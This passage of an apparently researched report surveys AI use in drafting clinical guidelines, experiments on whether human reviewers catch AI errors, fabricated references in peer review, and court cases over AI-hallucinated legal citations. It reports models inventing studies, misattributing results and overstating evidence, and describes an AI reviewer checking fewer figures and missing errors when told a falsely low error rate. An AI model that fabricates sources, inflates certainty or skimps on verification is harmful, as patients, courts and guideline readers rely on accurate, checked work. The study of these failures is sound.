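Most tests of this step cover risk of bias, one of the five reasons a GRADE panel can lower its rating. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* compared ChatGPT-4o's assessments of trials with those of Cochrane authors and found moderate agreement overall, but only fair agreement on some parts of the assessment. *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* tested several models on a standard checklist for studies of medical tests. The models got between 67% and 77% of the answers right, and an answer counted as right only if the reasoning was also sound.

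*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) describes two machine-learning tools that rate GRADE's separate elements. The first, URSE, was 97% accurate on imprecision, 90% on inconsistency (differences between the studies' results) and 73% on risk of bias. Imprecision depends largely on numbers that software can read from a table, whereas judging bias requires working out how the investigators ran the trial. The second tool, EvidenceGRADEr, did reasonably well on risk of bias but very badly on inconsistency, scoring 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tools' figures aren't directly comparable because the developers used different measures and data.

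Even with a small error rate on each element, URSE would get all three right for only about 64% of outcomes if its mistakes were independent. One wrong element can move a rating by a whole level. A tool that missed the bias in the selvorin trials would have allowed the wording "probably reduces" in the guideline instead of "may reduce".

The developers of Core GRADE argue on the website of the EBHC Conference, a meeting on evidence-based health care, that AI can speed up technical tasks but cannot yet replace the deliberation that the method needs. The moderate agreement figures are consistent with that view but do not prove it, because experts also rate the same evidence differently. A fairer test would compare how much the model disagrees with each expert with how much the experts disagree with one another.

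### From evidence to a recommendation

Boyle and colleagues tried to produce a whole guideline with AI tools. They took the questions from a guideline on appendicitis surgery by SAGES, an American surgical society, and prompted the tools through each stage. The tools could analyse data and follow GRADE's steps to a recommendation. On a standard quality scale for surgical guidelines, the AI guideline scored 119 and the SAGES guideline 156, although their scores were within two points in 19 of 24 areas. The scale mainly measures how well a panel developed and reported its guideline, so similar scores do not show that the advice was equally sound.

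Knauer and colleagues set a harder test, because their models had no finished guideline to copy. Onkopedia, the guideline portal of the cancer and blood specialists' societies in German-speaking countries, had been confidentially revising its 2021 lymphoma guideline since February 2024. In August 2025, the researchers gave the 2021 text to o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked them to search for new evidence and propose an update. Onkopedia published its own revision in October. Two specialists listed 30 substantive changes in that revision and gave each model one point for every change it fully predicted and half a point for every partial match.

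The OpenAI model scored 40% and Gemini 36.7%. A third clinician, who did not know which model had written which draft, gave similar scores. Both models did fairly well on new drugs and on the classification of the disease, but neither predicted any of the four changes on radiotherapy. A missed change isn't necessarily a mistake, since the committee may have overlooked evidence, and it rewrote large parts of the text in this revision.

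The factual errors are clearer failures. The researchers counted 62 errors in the OpenAI model's draft and 36 in Gemini's. The OpenAI model invented 12 studies. It gave the wrong data in 15 places, a category that includes attributing one real trial's results to another. It also repeatedly swapped papers' first and last authors. When the researchers checked the drafts' figures for outcomes such as survival times against the original papers, 20 of Gemini's 23 were correct, but only 16 of the OpenAI model's 26 were.

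The same OpenAI model had extracted data almost perfectly when asked about one study at a time, but in its draft it got 11 of 13 results right in the first half and 5 of 13 in the second. The researchers suggest that models lose focus in long pieces of writing, though they accept that other technical limits could explain the drop. The numbers are small, but the drop is a good reason to check the end of an AI draft as carefully as the beginning.

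Both models also overstated the evidence. They described modest effects as practice-changing, and Gemini often presented early-phase results as grounds for standard care. The drafts replaced an established drug combination with a newer one, whereas the committee kept both as options. Although the guideline was for German-speaking countries, the drafts also presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as the current standard of care. A reference check would not detect this kind of error, because the drugs and approvals are real.

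Both models date from 2025. The newer research agents in the *OpenBioRQ* test invented under 1% of their identifiers, so a current model would probably not put twelve fictitious studies into one draft. Models may improve more slowly at weighing evidence. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (Wang and Chen, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude 4 and two other models on more than 20,000 questions. Accuracy was about 90% on questions from structured guidelines but 50% to 60% on questions from systematic reviews, and all the models struggled with ambiguous evidence. Reviews, unlike guidelines, often leave the reader to judge what the results mean. Panels work from reviews, so the lower figure is closer to their task. Giving the models the top three articles from a PubMed search raised accuracy by 23%.

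### Wording the recommendation

A model can state a correct recommendation too firmly. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* compared GPT-5's answers with statements from four European guidelines on the large bowel. The answers followed the guidelines closely, but GPT-5 tended to turn the statements into firm advice regardless of the quality of the evidence, which the researchers call "certainty inflation". In the selvorin guideline, this would mean changing "we suggest" to "patients should receive".

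GPT-5's wording matched the evidence better when the researchers told it to reflect the strength of each recommendation and the quality of the evidence. They treat this as a proof of concept because the prompt specified the result they wanted. They also propose that tools display the recommendation and the quality of the evidence separately. Both remedies require someone to have rated the evidence correctly. But wording is probably the easiest of these faults to fix for a panel that already has a GRADE rating beside every statement.

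### Using models to check guidelines

Knauer and colleagues concluded that the models were more useful for reviewing guidelines than for writing them. In December 2025 they used Gemini to list suspected errors in 28 recently updated Onkopedia guidelines, used the OpenAI model to check the list, and then verified every item themselves. The median guideline had 16.5 language or formatting errors, including misspelt names of chemotherapy regimens.

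The models also found substantive errors in most of the guidelines. One was a faulty formula for the Sokal score, which doctors use to estimate risk in chronic myeloid leukaemia. It could have made a high-risk patient look low-risk and changed their first treatment. The researchers found no errors that put patients in direct danger. Each guideline cost less than 50 cents to process and took 10 to 15 minutes to verify by hand. Nobody reread all 28 guidelines to see what the models had missed, so a model finding no errors in a guideline would be weak evidence that it has none.

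Models are less reliable when they grade a guideline's overall quality. Altammami and colleagues found two studies that compared models with people using AGREE II, a standard quality scale. In both, the models gave higher marks. The average difference was 12.5 percentage points in one study, though it varied widely between guidelines. In the other, it was between 22 and 60 points, depending on the section of the scale. Appraisers are supposed to notice when a guideline leaves out details, such as who took part, but models tended to treat the requirement as met.

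Models also need to be told to look for errors. During the drafting test, one model copied a trial registration number from a published paper, though the number was one digit too short. Software could have rejected it by counting the digits.

### Errors in published guidelines

No one appears to have shown that a language model introduced an error into a published clinical guideline. The invented studies and wrong results all come from test drafts that researchers commissioned, and the faulty Sokal formula was in a guideline that had passed human review.

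This is weak reassurance, because hardly anyone has looked. Altammami and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of automation in guideline development and found none that evaluated a tool inside an operating guideline programme. The ARIA study comes close to doing so, but the review by Altammami and colleagues starts with the search for evidence, so it doesn't cover the choice of questions. Readers can't tell whether a model or a person made a mistake unless the panel discloses which passages a model drafted.

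Errors can also enter through the reviews a panel relies on, some of which cite the fabricated papers identified in the Columbia University audit. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) found that published studies of models in review work seldom included safeguards readers could verify.

### What guideline bodies require

The Guidelines International Network (GIN), an association of guideline developers, has the broadest policy. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines International Network*, set out eight principles for using AI in guidelines: transparency, preplanning, additionality (bringing a real benefit), credibility, ethics, accountability, compliance and evaluation. The principles apply from planning a guideline to appraising it. They don't include detailed instructions for particular tools, and developers have some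 freedom in how to apply them.

A planned extension to GIN's checklist for guideline developers should be more specific. In *Protocol for the Creation of the Guidelines International Network–McMaster Guideline Development Checklist*, Marques‐Cruz, Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues (2025) plan to write it by first asking a language model to suggest items, then revising the list in a working group, testing it with users and seeking final approval. In April 2026 GIN's *About the Artificial Intelligence Working Group* still listed the extension as an aim, and GIN does not appear to have published it since.

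Cochrane and its partners have more detailed rules, but these apply to systematic reviews. Their statement, by Flemyng and colleagues, allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's methods or integrity. Authors remain responsible for the result and must declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement. The statement lists these judgements: which studies are eligible, how biased they are, what data to extract, how certain the evidence is under GRADE, and how to summarise its strength. Authors should name the tool, its version and the date, justify its use and describe how they verified its output. They generally don't need to declare AI that only improved spelling, grammar or structure.

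Cochrane's group for rapid reviews, which shorten some steps to save time, is stricter. Gartlehner and colleagues tell authors not to fully automate any step, and require a person to verify all AI output and make the final decisions. Authors who use a language model must also record its version and their prompts. The group encourages using AI as a second check on tasks done by only one person. In November 2025 it called fully autonomous reviews "a distant prospect", even though it knew of the otto-SR results. Given those results, that forecast seems too cautious for screening and extraction, though not necessarily for interpreting the evidence.

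In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the health service should fund, partly using economic models of their costs and benefits. NICE's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (2025), from its HTA Lab, covers those models. Organisations that submit a model remain accountable for its contents. They should have experts review AI output at critical stages, check for hallucinations, and keep logs that show which AI model version and prompt produced each result. The logs should also include data sources that the developers considered but left out. The principles are advisory, do not override NICE's manual, and were not written for clinical guidelines.

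The World Health Organization (WHO) does not appear to have a rule on drafting its guidelines with AI. WHO's *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026) recommends that AI complement human judgement and that people oversee it, but this is a discussion paper about health policy in general. None of the extra chapters that WHO lists for its guideline handbook is about AI. WHO's Guidelines Review Committee checks the methods of each guideline, so it could ask about AI use without a new rule.

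### How well the rules cover the errors

Cochrane's rules explicitly cover screening, extraction and certainty ratings. The rapid reviews group requires a person to verify all AI output, which would remove most of the saving in screening. The reductions of 62% to 97% in screening work assume that nobody reads the records the model rejects, but a person verifying all the output would have to read them. The requirement makes sense when the model is used as a second reader. A team that wants the full saving would need a different safeguard, such as checking a random sample of the rejected records to estimate how many relevant studies remain among them.

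The rules give the least guidance on turning evidence into recommendations, the step where the lymphoma drafts overstated evidence and applied foreign drug approvals. Cochrane's statement covers text about the implications for decisions, but it binds review authors, while guideline panels follow their own organisations' rules. GIN's principles do apply to panels and would support asking them to disclose that a model drafted a recommendation, but they don't explain how to check whether the model gave weak evidence too much weight or relied on another country's drug approvals.

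The general duties to verify AI output cover invented studies and wrong results. Flemyng and colleagues let authors decide how much to check, so a team could open ten references out of a hundred and report that it had done so. The report would be honest and readers could judge it, but the check could easily miss a cluster of errors in the second half of a draft. NICE's logs would help a checker trace a wrong number to the prompt that produced it, once somebody had noticed that the number was wrong.

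Cochrane generally doesn't require authors to report using a model to polish the grammar of a finished summary, so a dropped "may" could go unnoticed. Comparing the verbs before and after the edit would catch this in a few minutes.

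## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

The rules for guideline work rely on a person to check what a model writes, and some government agencies plan to have staff proofread regulations that a model has drafted. Researchers have tested this kind of checking by giving professionals model output containing errors. People catch some errors, but they also accept wrong answers on questions they would have got right alone. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. Most of the experiments concern medical diagnosis, so they are indirect evidence about people who review guidelines, standards or briefs.

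### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to judge their output critically. Consulting ChatGPT-4o's suggestions was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did so. Half the physicians got error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

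Physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average and those given suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, but the second group saw errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that had them. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap came from being misled by wrong suggestions and how much came from not having correct ones.

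Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A real product would probably err less often, but that would also give radiologists more reason to trust it.

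Harm from wrong AI predictions can be rare when the model is very good. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases with and without a specialised model. Of 5,264 assisted readings, 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. But the model was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so about one in ten of its wrong predictions led to harm.

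### Help that raises the average

AI help can improve accuracy overall and still introduce new errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer and cited passages from a retrieval tool called CORA. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

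The researchers also asked physicians whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no passage supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The passages came from real guidelines and a textbook, and many presumably covered the right disease or drug without establishing the answer.

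These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians may already have been less sure of themselves on some questions. The result is still worrying for official texts, because citing a real source that doesn't support the claim is also the most common citation error that research agents make. A reviewer who glances at such a source may become more confident in a false statement.

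Other trials have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and another in which doctors using it made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but doctors working with the model did not clearly beat the model alone. They should have beaten it if they had reliably kept its correct answers and caught its mistakes.

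### Lawyers and analysts

No trial appears to have given practising lawyers a brief with planted false citations. The nearest evidence is a randomised trial of 127 law students, which Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues describe in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), students using Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, handed in about as many hallucinations as students using no AI. Students using OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval wrote better analysis but left hallucinations in their work. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% on five of the six tasks.

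Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that in a second trial with about 100 students, AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and early use did not weaken their later understanding of the law. The students in both trials did their own legal work. A supervisor who receives a finished draft hasn't done the research and may find its errors harder to see.

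For analysts, *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) cites an experiment with management consultants. On a task that researchers chose because the model handled it badly, consultants with AI finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

Small errors are harder to notice than large ones. *EduPanel* (2026) planted wrong scores among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts detected 55% of the errors that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off. They often left their own ratings unchanged even after spotting a problem. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" in a guideline is also a small error.

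### Training, warnings and time

The Pakistani physicians' training did not prevent automation bias. All of them had received it, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without the training.

Armin Alimardani of the University of Wollongong taught law students to verify AI output and then studied 28 of their assignments. He reports in the Australian legal magazine LSJ that wholly invented sources were rare, but several students attributed wrong content to real ones. One wrote that self-driving vehicles might remove up to nine in ten cars from city streets. The source gave that figure only for shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Alimardani suggests that students start out cautious and become less so as they keep reading polished text, which he calls "verification drift". This explanation is plausible, but he had no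 comparison group.

General warnings do little to help people catch AI errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people check AI answers. Telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a particular system tends to fail worked better, improving error detection in three kinds of task. A guideline panel could apply this by telling reviewers that its model overstates early-phase trials, a fault found in the models in the lymphoma test.

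Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to a model when they saw its answer before forming their own. A panel could therefore rate the selvorin evidence before seeing the model's rating, though nobody can do this for every sentence of a long draft. Prompts that make users stop and think have weaker support. In the writing experiment in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people prompted about the assumptions in an AI's plan missed fewer errors than people given "what if" prompts, but neither group differed significantly from people given no prompt.

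There is little evidence on whether extra time helps. Everyone in the Pakistani trial had the same 75 minutes. The doctors who took longer with GPT-4 did so because they were using it, so their better scores can't be credited to the extra time.

### Fabricated references that passed peer review

Scientific papers provide a natural experiment on whether reviewers catch AI errors. Experts review the papers before publication, and anyone can later search the reference lists for works that don't exist.

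NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has three to five reviewers read each paper. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 with software that flags references it cannot find, and its staff then checked each flag. They confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) searched 17,842 papers from three major conferences on language processing and found at least one fabricated reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Most of the affected papers seem to have had only one or two, among dozens of real ones. The organisers of one of the conferences, ACL, ran their own search before publishing the 2026 papers. They found citations to non-existent work in over 100 papers they had already accepted, and rejected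 them. Reviewers had caught other papers with such citations earlier, so peer review does stop some.

The largest study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked 111 million references, then compared 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references with their published journal versions. It reports that 85.3% of the hallucinated references survived. The true figure for fabricated references may be lower, because some untraceable references are real works missing from the databases, and editors had no reason to remove those. The sample also excludes preprints that journals rejected.

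Reviewers mainly judge a paper's methods and argument, and many probably never look at the reference list, so these findings don't show that experts can't recognise a fake reference. Sources could also go unchecked on a standards committee if every member assumes somebody else has looked them up.

### False alarms

The searches also flagged many real references. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged 2,950 papers, but the researchers confirmed a fabricated reference in only 295 of them. False flags typically occurred because the software misread the PDF or the titles didn't quite match. About 5% of papers with one flagged reference had a real problem, compared with 77% of those with four or more. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 828 references in computing education papers whose authors didn't seem to match the database. In 229 cases the published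 paper was correct and the database record was wrong.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking tools on 104 references, 71 of them sound and 33 with problems. RefChecker caught the most bad references, 32, but also flagged 36 of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the bad references. At the rates in this test, the tools would each raise between 84 and 222 false alarms on a document with 297 real references. The test used only three documents, so results on other texts could be quite different.

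The Columbia audit raised far fewer false alarms, partly because it relied on references' identifiers. This meant leaving out the references without identifiers, about 23% of those in its papers. Many engineering reports and government documents also lack identifiers.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

Suppose a draft guideline has 300 citations, each with an independent 1% chance of being false. On average, three will be false. The chance that all 300 are sound is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the draft has about a 95% chance of containing at least one false citation.

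Suppose that exactly three of 300 citations are false and a reviewer checks 30 at random. The chance that the sample misses all three is (270 × 269 × 268) / (300 × 299 × 298), or about 73%. In that case, the reviewer may well report that the citations are in order.

| Citations checked, of 300 | Chance of finding at least one of the three | Chance of finding all three |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27% | 0.1% |
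| 100 | 71% | 4% |
| 189 | 95% | 25% |
| 295 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The table assumes that the reviewer recognises a false citation on opening it. Even then, the reviewer would have to check nearly every citation to remove rare errors. If false citations come in clusters, fewer drafts will contain any, but a random sample can still miss a small cluster.

Spot checks are much better at revealing common errors. If 36 of the 300 citations (12%) point to real sources that don't support the claim, a rate within the range that *OpenBioRQ* found for research agents, a random sample of 30 will include at least one about 98% of the time. The reviewer can then return the draft or read the rest of the sources. It makes sense to look up every citation, using software as much as possible, and to read a random sample of the sources along with every source behind an important recommendation.

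A sample with no errors is weak evidence of a low error rate. If 12% of a tool's citations were faulty, a sample of 30 would have no errors only about 2% of the time, but at a 5% error rate this would happen about 21% of the time.

### When checking takes longer than writing

Software can do a lookup in a few seconds and a person in perhaps a minute, but reading the sources takes far longer. Alimardani needed several hours per assignment to compare each claim with its source, and found errors he had missed when he first read the work. He concludes that for some tasks, using AI and then checking everything may take longer than traditional legal research.

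Software can do some of the checking, though it too raises false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested models on excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the errors, but judging by the reported accuracy score, roughly six in ten of its flags were wrong. In results by error type from the previous month's version of the paper, GPT-5 found 84% of the misrepresented holdings but only 18% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

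Whether a model saves time depends largely on how much of the original job was reading. An expert writing the selvorin chapter by hand might spend 25 hours reading 100 sources (15 minutes each) and 10 hours writing, for a total of 35 hours. With a model, drafting the same chapter might take an hour of the expert's time. If the expert then reads all 100 sources, the total is 26 hours, about a quarter less. If the model cites 150 sources, the total is 38.5 hours, and checking the draft takes longer than writing the chapter by hand. This is a realistic worry because Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document, and less familiar ones.

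Lijo makes the same point with OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional tasks. OpenAI announced that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. The GDPval paper puts the speedup for GPT-5 at 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews each result and redoes the failures.

Lijo also works out when checking is worth the time. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error, fixing it takes 10 minutes, and an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes later. If a draft contains an error, a minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding it and saving 590 minutes. Checking therefore saves time on average if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. The reviewer should stop once the remaining chance of an error falls to about that level. In this simple model, improving the AI makes the work faster but not more accurate until the AI's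 error rate drops below 0.85%, because the reviewer checks less as the AI improves.

People may stop checking too early because they trust the model too much. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking figures in short business briefs. When he told it that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may behave differently, but a study that measured only the time spent reviewing would have rated the less careful reviewer as better.

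A team can't safely skip checking just because a model seems reliable. Lijo calculates that the team would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. An organisation that publishes ten guidelines a year would need about 35 years to check that many.

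## Court records of fabricated citations

The main evidence on practising lawyers comes from court decisions, which have described thousands of filings with false citations. A judge who finds a citation to a case that doesn't exist often asks who wrote the brief, what tool they used and who checked it, and then publishes the answers. These decisions are the largest public record of errors in AI drafts, but they cover only the errors that someone caught.

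### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had filed it too late under the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases showing that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline. He had practised only in state courts, and he used ChatGPT for the research.

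In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury because his colleague Schwartz was not admitted to the federal court. Judge Kevin Castel found that LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases it cited, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cited cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. Castel also searched, failed to find several of them, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got an extension by falsely telling the court that he was on vacation, then filed excerpts that Schwartz had obtained from ChatGPT.

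One excerpt was from *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the invented decision that Westlaw and Lexis later loaded by mistake. It begins as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese that the airline overbooked his flight and refused to let him board in Bangkok. One of its three supposed judges sat on a different court, and its docket number belonged to another case. Some of the decisions it cites do not exist, and others are real but irrelevant.

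Schwartz had tried the simplest check, looking up the full text of *Varghese*, and couldn't find it. He didn't take this as a sign that the case was fake. He told the court that he had thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to access, adding, "I just never thought it could be made up."

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. According to the Southern District of New York's summary of *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), they also had to write to Mata and to each judge they had falsely named as the author of an invented opinion. Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the truth in March or April, when Avianca and the court first questioned the cases. They began to do so only in late May, and he found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith.

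Other courts have since cited the *Mata* decision more than 260 times. According to UNC Law Library, only one has cited *Varghese*, and it did so to warn about invented cases.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025 because he could find little data on them. His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if it discusses AI use more than in passing and the court finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details.

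Each entry lists the kinds of error the court described. The table shows how many of the 50 latest entries in a January 2026 copy of the database include each kind. An entry can appear in more than one row.

| Class of error | Meaning | Entries, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The case, rule or exhibit does not exist | 47 |
| False quotes | The source is real but does not contain the quoted words | 11 |
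| Misrepresented | The source is real but does not say what the filing claims | 16 |
| Outdated advice | A court has since overturned the case | 2 |

The first class consists mostly of what this report calls "fabricated citations." The report calls false quotes "misattributed citations" and misrepresented sources "unsupporting citations." *Mata* has entries in all three classes.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells American legal data, analysed a copy downloaded on 12 October, when the total was 2,184. Of the 1,492 US cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Most of the rest involved expert witnesses, prosecutors or judges.

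Vaquill counts 4 US decisions involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. These add up to 586, one short of the total, probably because one row in the file has no date.

Lexis and Westlaw, the two big American legal databases, each put a warning on opinions that discuss suspected hallucinations, so each has its own tally. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found about 720 federal cases in Charlotin's list, 673 on Lexis and 645 on Westlaw. The state court figures were much further apart, at about 340, 216 and 152. The federal count is therefore probably fairly complete for published decisions, but any one list of state decisions may miss many.

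Coverage of other countries is harder to judge. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps his own list, which reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

### What the record leaves out

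A case enters the database only if someone notices the error and a court writes about it, so the database favours errors that are easy to prove. Of the 50 January entries, 47 involve fabricated material and only 16 involve a misrepresented source. Studies of medical papers and research agents, by contrast, found that citations that didn't support the claim were far more common than invented ones. The difference is probably because judges notice a missing case much more easily than a misdescribed one, though lawyers might instead make a different mix of errors from doctors or research agents.

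Courts often infer that AI was involved. Vaquill found that 321 of the 587 US entries for lawyers list the tool as "Implied" and another 145 as "Unidentified". In the January sample, only two of the 50 entries list a specific tool, both times ChatGPT. The inference is usually reasonable because invented cases were very rare before language models, though Liu and colleagues cite an American court order from 2009 that discusses one.

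Typing errors can also look like invented citations. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson describe a brief, written before language models were widespread, that cited a real case to volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276. A judge who couldn't find the case in volume 216 today might well suspect that a chatbot had invented it. Several invented cases in one filing are much stronger evidence of AI use than a single wrong number.

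Some of the entries are also questionable. In a January 2026 entry about a suit against the city of Topeka, Charlotin notes that the court did not determine whether the brief contained hallucinations, though his own citation checker found at least two. Two other entries, from the same Maryland court on the same day, appear to concern the same case under slightly different names. A few such errors hardly affect a total of more than 2,000.

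Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), Clio, which sells software to lawyers, compares about 955 documented American cases of AI hallucinations with roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. This comparison understates the risk because many lawsuits end without a brief that cites case law, and nobody has checked the citations in most of the others.

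KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of civil suits, excluding debt collection cases, filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026.

Liu and colleagues give a rough idea of how many invented cases unchecked drafts would contain. They asked eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT for the same 92 kinds of legal document and looked up more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented or misidentified 6.57% of the cases it cited. At that rate, if the errors were independent, about half of all drafts with ten citations would contain at least one false case. Courts have reported far fewer than that rate would suggest. Perhaps most people check their drafts or use better tools, or perhaps most false citations go unnoticed. We can't tell which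 from the database.

A court could measure how often filings contain fabricated citations by taking a random sample of filings each year and looking up every citation, as the Columbia University audit did with medical papers. The resulting error rate would not depend on anyone complaining.

### Which lawyers appear in it

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, which Charlotin had listed by October 2025. Pfefferkorn traced the lawyers to 129 firms and public offices. Half of these were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Only two firms, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer who submitted the suspect filing represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

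These shares do not show that small firms misuse AI more often, since small practices make up much of the American profession. A fair comparison would need the number of briefs each kind of firm files. There are still good reasons to expect a difference. A lawyer working alone has no colleague to check citations and may not be able to afford a full research subscription. Schwartz's firm, for example, had only limited access to federal cases. Pfefferkorn also points to heavy caseloads, illness and caring duties, which caused mistakes long before AI.

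Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four cases within 30 days. Only 34 of the 114 decisions named the AI tool. ChatGPT was named in 18 of these, but others involved products from Westlaw and LexisNexis, so a firm that banned ChatGPT for research would prevent only some of the errors.

### An appeal drafted with a legal research tool

In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed lawyer filed false quotations despite using a professional product. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug charges and was appealing a sentence lengthened because of his leadership role. His lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload the trial documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, which produced a first draft. Howe then worked on it for six hours.

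The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) explains how the judges became suspicious. The file containing the main brief was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". When they read the brief closely, they found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited, although all three sources were real. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it.

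A search for the case names would not have revealed the errors. Howe missed them when he read the draft, and he admitted that he had not properly verified it. Six hours of editing had evidently improved the text but had not included checking its sources. The judges found the errors themselves, and their opinion mentions no objection from the prosecution.

The court removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. It credited him with answering promptly and candidly, and noted that he had no disciplinary record in 40 years. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

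### Prosecutors

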